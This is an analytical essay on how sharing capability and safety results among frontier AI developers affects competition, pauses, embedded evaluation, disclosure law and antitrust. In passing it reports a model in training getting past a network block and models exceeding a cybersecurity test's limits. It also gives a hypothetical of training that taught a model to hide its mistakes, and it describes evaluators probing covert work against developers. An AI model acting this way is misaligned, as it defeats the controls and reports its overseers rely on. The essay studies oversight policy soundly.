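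Altman's post is unusually direct evidence, because in it the head of a frontier developer mentioned both a rival's model, R1, and earlier releases of his own. But he didn't say which OpenAI models would come out early or give any old or new dates, so the post doesn't show how far any release moved. The technology site BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, R1 could have changed o3's release date but not the decision to build it. Altman also had good reason to reassure customers and investors that week, and the promise committed him to little.

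DeepSeek published much more than scores, so the episode can't show what the scores alone would have done. *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company gave away the model, described its training in a research paper, and claimed to have spent far less and used far fewer Nvidia chips than its US competitors. OpenAI learned from the scores that a competitor had caught up with o1. The research paper was probably more useful to companies that had no such model yet and could copy the method. Altman mainly praised the price, which nobody could have worked out from a benchmark score.

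### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google's launch of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 comes closer to that test, because Google sold access to the model without giving it away. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red", Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025), Altman wanted staff to pause projects such as advertising and improve ChatGPT, because its traffic was slowing and he feared losing customers to Google. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

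Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). But unnamed sources told The Verge that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and brought it forward under pressure from competitors. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, which relays The Verge's report, adds that OpenAI did not comment in time for publication.

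Both accounts can be true. Ten days, the time between the memo and the release, is too short to build a frontier model, and Altman had reportedly said that OpenAI's next reasoning model already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. So Google's launch may have changed the release date of GPT-5.2 without being the reason OpenAI built it. If the sources were right about the original plan, the date moved by at most 20 days.

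IBTimes UK reported that some OpenAI employees apparently wanted to delay the release and develop the model further. This doesn't show that they wanted more time for safety tests or that OpenAI skipped any. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected the code red to end in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). Companies may therefore hurry in response to a threat that turns out smaller than expected.

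### Mythos Preview, a result without a product on general sale

When Anthropic published Mythos Preview's hacking results in April 2026, hardly anyone could use the model. Most competitors couldn't buy access to it, and they lost few customers to it. The episode is therefore a better guide to the effect of sharing a result than R1 or Gemini 3. If such news alone starts a rush, competitors should have hurried to sell a similar model.

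OpenAI doesn't seem to have rushed in that way. Like Anthropic, it announced a dangerous capability and restricted access to it. In August, OpenAI explained that it had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" in cyber capability, one level below "Critical". For the release of Astra, its first Critical model, it prepared stronger safeguards and limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

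OpenAI's own rules already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and the reasons it gave that August came from its own tests and research, so it may not have been copying Anthropic's restraint. Mythos Preview is also unlikely to have been the reason for building Astra, because four months is probably too short to plan, train and test a flagship model from scratch.

A company can also learn about its rivals from its own results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If developers already assume that their competitors are a few months behind, news confirming this will change their plans less.

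Anthropic's Dario Amodei has listed the delay of Mythos among decisions that show the company's commitment to safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Anthropic gave something up in these decisions but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. What Anthropic gave up doesn't show how much its competitors gained.

### How often the lead changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of each model's capability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

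At least five of those 17 changes were probably a company beating its own record. Globaia, an organisation that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 occasions on which the record passed from one developer to another, even though its count starts earlier and ends later than The Decoder's.

These figures show that the leading developers are close competitors, but not that publishing results made them so. Suppose two companies each release a better model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, and each new model slightly beats the last one from either company. The lead would change every seven weeks even if neither company looked at the other's scores. Frontier developers also published scores throughout the period, so there is no time without publication to compare. More competitors, more money and more frequent releases would all shorten the average lead. Sharing results might also shorten it by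 helping laggards catch up, or lengthen it if companies used what they learned to slow down together.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules both take competitors into account, so information about a rival can change what each company requires of itself.

OpenAI's safety rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. When it announced the revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

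The argument for such a clause is that a strict filter prevents less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The argument against it, which Fortune (2025) reported among the criticisms of the revision, is that if every developer had the same rule, all of them could relax their safeguards towards the level of the least careful one. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80 per cent. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would hardly change, it could relax its filters to 85 per cent and still be more careful than the rival.

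To use the clause, OpenAI needs to know both that the rival's model is dangerous and that its safeguards are weak. If OpenAI saw only a capability result, it could mistake a well-protected model for a reason to relax its own safety rules. A safety result showing that the rival's safeguards work would prevent that mistake, so sharing both results is safer than sharing the capability result alone.

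OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the clause may change. The other changes it announced that month made its safeguards stricter.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In the July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to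 do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore made the change because of what it expected competitors to do, not because of news about any particular model.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, a model that reached a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. A strict rule for one company can therefore make that company's published capability results less trustworthy.

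The new commitments apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic will consider a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | Delay development and release as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
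| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one of them has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

News about rivals' capabilities can weaken the first commitment. Suppose Anthropic is holding back a model because it believes its nearest competitor is a year behind, and then learns that the gap is two months. It could decide that it no longer has a significant lead, which would end its commitment to wait. News that competitors are further behind than it thought would have the opposite effect. Secrecy can also weaken the commitment, which requires clear evidence that Anthropic may lack if competitors reveal nothing.

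Safety news can tighten the second commitment, but only if it covers every competitor close to such a model. If there are three and only two publish convincing safety cases, Anthropic has no obligation to match them. Under the rules, Anthropic also doesn't promise to delay if a competitor is close and careless, which is the case that originally worried it. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the commitments don't cover, and it clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026).

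Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so shared results would be immediately useful under these rules. A competitor that wanted Anthropic to wait would also benefit from proving how far it was behind Anthropic, though its own investors would probably object.

It is unclear how soon the commitments will matter. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That would not by itself meet the July definition, because AI's help might only be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. The same month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Whether the commitment about a lead applies also depends on how close Anthropic believes its competitors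 are.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Date | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic | All its cybersecurity tests | A search for accidents like the one OpenAI had disclosed |
| Early August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements | Astra's cyber results |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare models for release; its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's results |
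| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had got past a network block |
| Autumn | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | More time needed to meet its safety standards |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, until January at the earliest | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it |

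Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the details of the August training pauses, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, gives the length of the September pause. OpenAI confirmed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and said its new safety requirements slowed releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks.

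The companies say most of these decisions followed their own accidents or test results. The clearest exception is Anthropic's halt in July, which was prompted by a rival's disclosure of an accident rather than a capability. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, which is hard to reconcile with a coordinated slowdown.

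Anthropic's November delay began within two months of OpenAI's September pause, so it looks more like a response in kind. But Amodei had publicly called for slower development in September, and he described the delay as proactive and did not present it as a response to OpenAI. The delay also let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. Both companies faced similar pressure from the public and governments, which alone could have made them act alike.

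It is harder to tell whether anyone used the pauses to get ahead. OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure. When the median lead lasts seven weeks, a competitor can easily take first place during a pause without having changed its plans. Eleven days is less than a quarter of that time, and six weeks is most of it, so Anthropic probably took the larger competitive risk. (The effect of delaying initial training would appear only months later, when the model was due for release.)

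The timing of the announcements also made it hard for rivals to follow. OpenAI apparently disclosed its two-week pause only after it had ended, though it announced the hold on its largest run ten days before lifting it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing, a company slows down partly because it expects its rival to notice and slow down too. Anthropic's delay was better suited to prompting that response, because competitors heard of it at least a month before it was due to end.

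Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He argued that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on the next one immediately, and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. The gap suggests how much longer a company may agree to wait if its competitors have to wait too.

Amodei is more optimistic about the effect of a good example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, safety news can travel between competitors without any formal exchange, though the only evidence is Amodei's own account, and he benefits from the story. He concedes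 that the example works best if Anthropic leads in capability, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that others will then race on both capability and safety, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

### A capability measure published for competitors

On 30 November OpenAI also published something closer to a deliberate exchange, a record of how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

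exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI called the figures competitively sensitive but said it wanted developers to have a shared measure on which they could base common safety thresholds.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Competitors therefore learn little about who is ahead, but they may learn more about whether OpenAI is speeding up or slowing down, since it can measure all its own models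 the same way. Competitors would need that kind of information for a mutual slowdown, and they would have to believe it.

### Why spending can't be traced to sharing

The available figures all suggest that investment is rising. Globaia reports that the computing power used for AI grows fivefold each year. thezvi notes that critics of Anthropic cite its deals for $500 billion of computing power. Neither figure is an industry total or separates safety work from capability work.

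Growth this fast hides any effect of a single disclosure. Fivefold growth in a year is about 50 per cent in three months. If news of a rival's model raised one quarter's growth from 50 to 52 per cent, nobody could distinguish that from the effect of an early chip delivery or a late data centre. Companies also sign contracts for computing power well before they use it, so spending in the months after a launch mostly reflects earlier decisions. They buy it for several reasons at once, including customer demand and cheaper finance.

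It isn't even clear whether a rival's results lead developers to spend more or less. R1's scores gave competitors a reason to spend more to stay ahead, but its claimed cost suggested that they might not need to. After its release, investors sold shares in technology and energy companies, apparently because they thought AI would need fewer chips. But if a training method halves the cost of an experiment, a developer can run twice as many experiments instead of saving half its budget.

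Shifts of effort within a company are easier to trace than changes in its total spending. In the code red, OpenAI reportedly moved effort from advertising to ChatGPT, which may not have changed its total spending. After the Hugging Face incident, it required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power they need, according to The Next Web. This substantial rise in safety spending was caused by OpenAI's own accident rather than anything a competitor had shared.

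## How contracts, regulators and competition law decide who learns what

In autumn 2026 the leading developers promised outside evaluators deep access to their unreleased models, then negotiated over what the evaluators could see and publish. Such negotiations are evidence of how much developers think disclosure would harm them, because a company has little reason to bargain over information it doesn't mind sharing. Some of the terms are routine, though, since technology companies usually forbid their partners to share confidential information.

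### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so they could check whether a company kept its safety commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Such embedded evaluators can examine a model during training and internal use, not only shortly before release. Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI.

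In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could also remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had done so, so a competitor reading the summary couldn't tell how much was missing.

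### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over publication as recently as the 5th. They said the companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. To prevent this, negotiators were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators work and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

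Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Its first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. If Faculty counts as new, its report would need Anthropic's approval. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

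The report is weak evidence of either company's final position, because its sources were anonymous and the talks were moving quickly. One source said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October. The report is better evidence of what worried the companies. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models can't forget it when working with the next, and the spillover models explain why a company would pay to prevent that.

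Evidence that a model is dangerous may also be a trade secret. Suppose an evaluator finds that a particular reward in training taught a model to hide its mistakes. Rivals need to know about the reward to avoid the same fault, but describing it would also reveal how the company trains its models. If the company removes the description, the published conclusion may be true but too vague to use.

A ban on simultaneous work at several companies would delay assessments. If an assessment takes four months and an organisation can work at only one company at a time, it needs two years to assess the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. By then, most of its early findings would concern obsolete models. The delay would be shorter if the ban applied to individuals, because an organisation could then send separate teams to different companies.

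Companies can also influence a report without deleting anything. METR and Redwood said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions from their Hugging Face incident report at OpenAI's request. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and editing, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Evaluators have little reason to invent such an admission, so it deserves more weight than either company's assurances.

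### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the voluntary accord in September. The accord called for independent evaluation but did not specify how to conduct it, which left each company to negotiate its own terms.

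| Assessor | Main question | What it may see | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; records of suspicious behavior | It may speak only to approved staff without involving OpenAI |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning? | Versions of the model saved during the run; records of its actions and of OpenAI's monitoring | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
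| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models and their written reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | Internal models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the publication terms. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals significantly affect the conclusions, Transluce can tell readers. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

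Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal.

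These terms improve on the summer's because readers will at least know when something important is missing. But they fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

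How much the restrictions matter depends on what an evaluator is trying to find out. Transluce can judge whether a test is any good without reading staff messages, but an evaluator investigating whether managers had ignored a warning would probably need them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI offers different terms to each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), a Spanish-language report, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons.

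The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, an embedded evaluator helps sustain a slowdown by shortening the time in which a company can get ahead undetected. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but competitors will learn nothing about it from the public report. They would have to trust the board's committee to act on a warning. For now, embedded evaluation probably does more to check OpenAI's own safety work than to reassure its rivals.

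The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, had set out stricter terms in an open letter on 18 September. Its members and other signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, asked for five things in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

- evaluators that control their reports and have no significant other business with the developer;
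- several evaluators with different expertise, free to report where they disagree;
- openness about methods, findings and access, with only time-limited redactions to protect certain critical interests;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable work.

OpenAI's choice of four organisations partly meets the second condition. Its right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is broader than the third condition allows, since almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, so Goodfire may not meet the first condition. But the letter allows some advance review, and so do evaluators that set their own rules. For example, SecureBio, which also assesses AI models, lets developers identify confidential business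 information in its reports before publication.

Because the companies fear leaks to rivals, it also matters who controls an evaluator. The Forum has a separate standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose whether a competitor of the company it is assessing owns it, but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling it. The open letter rules out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs. Both sides should want that rule, since it protects the developer's secrets and the evaluator's independence.

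### Reports that the law requires

Unlike a contract, which lasts only while both sides want it, a disclosure law applies even to developers that would rather not share information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

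The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on confidential reporting. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. They publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive details.

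| Channel | First recipient | What a competitor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and model report | Public | The developer's stated rules and a summary of its risk assessment |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | State office | Nothing directly |
| SB 53 incident reports | State office | Possibly something from anonymised yearly summaries, due from 2027 |
| EU model report | AI Office | Only what the published summary contains |

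Most frontier developers already published system cards, so the public reports probably tell rivals little new. The law makes it harder to stop publishing them, which matters if competition would otherwise make companies more secretive. It also lets a careful developer disclose a risk knowing that its rivals will have to do the same.

The confidential reports avoid most of the problem in the one-shot race models, because officials learn about a capability and competitors don't. This also means a company won't learn from the reports that a rival has slowed down unless officials pass the news on, and confidentiality rules restrict what officials can reveal. Anonymity offers limited protection in such a small industry. If a yearly summary mentions one serious break-in by an AI model, the other companies can probably guess whose model it was.

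Voluntary exchange is separate from these duties. The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop of the US standards agency NIST in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Telling other members about a jailbreak therefore doesn't notify a regulator, and officials who need the same warning have to get it another way.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would replace voluntary promises of embedded evaluation with a legal duty for frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht reported in mid-September that OpenAI supported the bill, which was still a proposal at the time. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, thought quick progress on AI regulation unlikely because the House was about to break for the November elections and would then prioritize military spending.

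Even mandatory evaluation might change little if failing has no consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behavior. She wanted measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults.

### Safety findings and release dates under competition law

Competition law restricts what companies can tell each other even when all of them want to share. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, without considering any benefits, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Article 101 of the EU treaty is similar, and specifically mentions agreements that limit production, technical development or investment.

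Companies can restrict competition merely by exchanging plans. Suppose two developers each intend to release a model in March because each fears that the other will release first. If both learn that the other can't be ready before June, both can wait until June, and their customers wait three more months for a better product. Exchanging prices can have the same effect. Companies can learn almost nothing from a jailbreak about when a rival will release its next model or what it will charge, so they can exchange jailbreaks with much less legal risk.

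A capability result can reveal a danger, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen, but a score for an unreleased model also indicates what a competitor will soon sell. A developer can reduce this problem by omitting the model's name and release date and by sending the result only to safety staff.

The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its exchange to comply with competition law. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing evaluations, strengthening safeguards or planning for incidents. This rule can bar a company from training a stronger model on a competitor's data, but executives who learn of a rival's progress may still be influenced by it when they set a release date.

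In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued the main US statement on a comparable exchange, the sharing of information about cyber threats. They said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. By analogy, the statement supports sharing information about jailbreaks and threats more than it supports sharing capability results. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made it harder for companies to predict how the agencies would treat less familiar arrangements.

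The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat the exchange of future prices or production plans as one of the most serious kinds of information sharing between competitors. The Commission has also restricted cooperation on technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The Commission accepted other parts of the carmakers' technical cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

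### Whether a joint slowdown needs an exemption

A developer that slows down on its own has not made an agreement, even if it does so because it saw a rival slow down. The slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's models requires no agreement, since each company responds only to what it observes. The legal risk begins when competitors promise each other to delay, which Alaga and Schuett recognised as an obstacle to their proposal for coordinated pauses.

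A safety motive may not be an adequate defence for companies that agree to limit competition. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. EU law is more flexible because it exempts some agreements that benefit consumers enough. An explicit agreement between companies to delay their models would still be risky in both the US and the EU without an exemption or a government order. A law that made every developer wait would remove most of the risk, and US companies are allowed to lobby for one together.

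OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson, who cites a Bloomberg report. Lehane said that collective safety outweighed the need to obtain an antitrust exemption, and compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. That explains why the companies began without an exemption, but it doesn't show that everything they might agree on is lawful. The aviation comparison fits shared accident reports better than a joint delay, because airlines that exchange safety findings still compete on routes and fares.

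Some US legislators evidently think more protection would help. According to Kitson, a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give companies a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and had reportedly become part of a defence bill. As described, the exemption would not cover an agreement to delay releases, so it would mostly protect the kinds of sharing that already carry the least legal risk.

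Critics of coordination fear that the largest companies would form a cartel in the name of safety. They could delay expensive improvements together, learn one another's plans, or adopt standards that smaller competitors can't afford. A hypothetical $20 million test would hardly affect a company with $20 billion in revenue but could keep a new company out of the market.

The fear is reasonable because a safety agreement and a cartel can have identical terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's market-share example, a binding agreement to stop together would at least halve the chance of disaster, but it would also be an agreement between two competitors to stop improving their products. A regulator would have to estimate the danger to decide whether customers were better off, and the companies asking for permission would hold most of the evidence. That is a strong reason to give regulators access to safety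 results before granting an exemption for anything broader than warnings.

### The planned standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the plan to a July essay in which Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led organisation modelled on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers.

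The best available account describes the new body as planned but not yet operating. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Reports that it has launched may stem from confusion with the Frontier Model Forum, which already exists, or with the informal cooperation that Lehane described.

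The companies also planned to create it without government oversight, whereas FINRA works under a federal agency. This difference matters because US courts have been more willing to exempt self-regulation from antitrust law when a public authority supervises it. A private body could still lawfully set technical standards and test models, but telling its members when they could release models would be harder to defend legally.

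Who does the testing will determine what the members learn. If the body employs its own evaluators and returns each result only to the company tested, competitors learn little about one another. In September Elon Musk proposed that the leading US companies and several Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals would then learn one another's capabilities directly and before the public did. That kind of knowledge makes the one-shot races more dangerous. Rivals would also be harder to deceive, because each could run its own tests.

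### One result, four recipients

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model breaks into a simulated company network without help in 12 of 20 attempts, while its previous model succeeded only once. The developer could send this result to a rival, an embedded evaluator, a regulator or the public.

| Recipient | What it can do with the result | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Test its own model, improve its safeguards, reconsider its release date | The terms of the exchange, if there are any |
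| Evaluator | Repeat the test, study the records, warn the board | Its contract |
| Regulator | Ask questions, compare developers, use its legal powers | Confidentiality rules and the limits of those powers |
| Public | Repair systems, press for new rules, attempt similar attacks | Lack of access to the model |

A rival's response to the developer's score would depend on its own model's results. If its model succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts, the rival learns little and may check its safeguards again. If its model succeeds in only two, the rival learns that it is behind and may hurry to catch up. The developer could partly avoid prompting that reaction by sending the test without the score. The rival could then test its own model for the danger, though it would still guess that the developer had a reason to send the test.

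An embedded evaluator can find out whether the result is reliable. With only 20 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. Another 200 attempts would reduce the uncertainty to about seven percentage points either way. The evaluator could also check whether the simulated network had unrealistically weak defences. Under terms like Transluce's, the evaluator could take its concerns to the board's committee but could not publish the result while the model remained internal.

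A regulator's powers depend on where it is. California's Office of Emergency Services might receive the result in a developer's summary of the risks from using the model internally, but it can't block a release. The EU's AI Office would normally get a full report only when the developer released the model in Europe. It can then demand information and, in a serious case, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

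Government testers can also warn a company about a problem without giving it another company's full results. OpenAI has disclosed that on 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute told it that models from OpenAI and one other developer had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's public account did not name the other developer. Such testing is largely voluntary, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with the institute and its US counterpart as voluntary agreements.

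A public announcement reaches the other three recipients and the people who run real networks. Those operators can repair known weaknesses before the model or a similar one becomes available, but they can't check the claim. Attackers also learn that such break-ins are now possible. The developer can gain some time for repairs by telling evaluators and officials first, then the companies whose software is at risk, and the public last. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview, so some of its competitors received the model while most of the public had only the system card.
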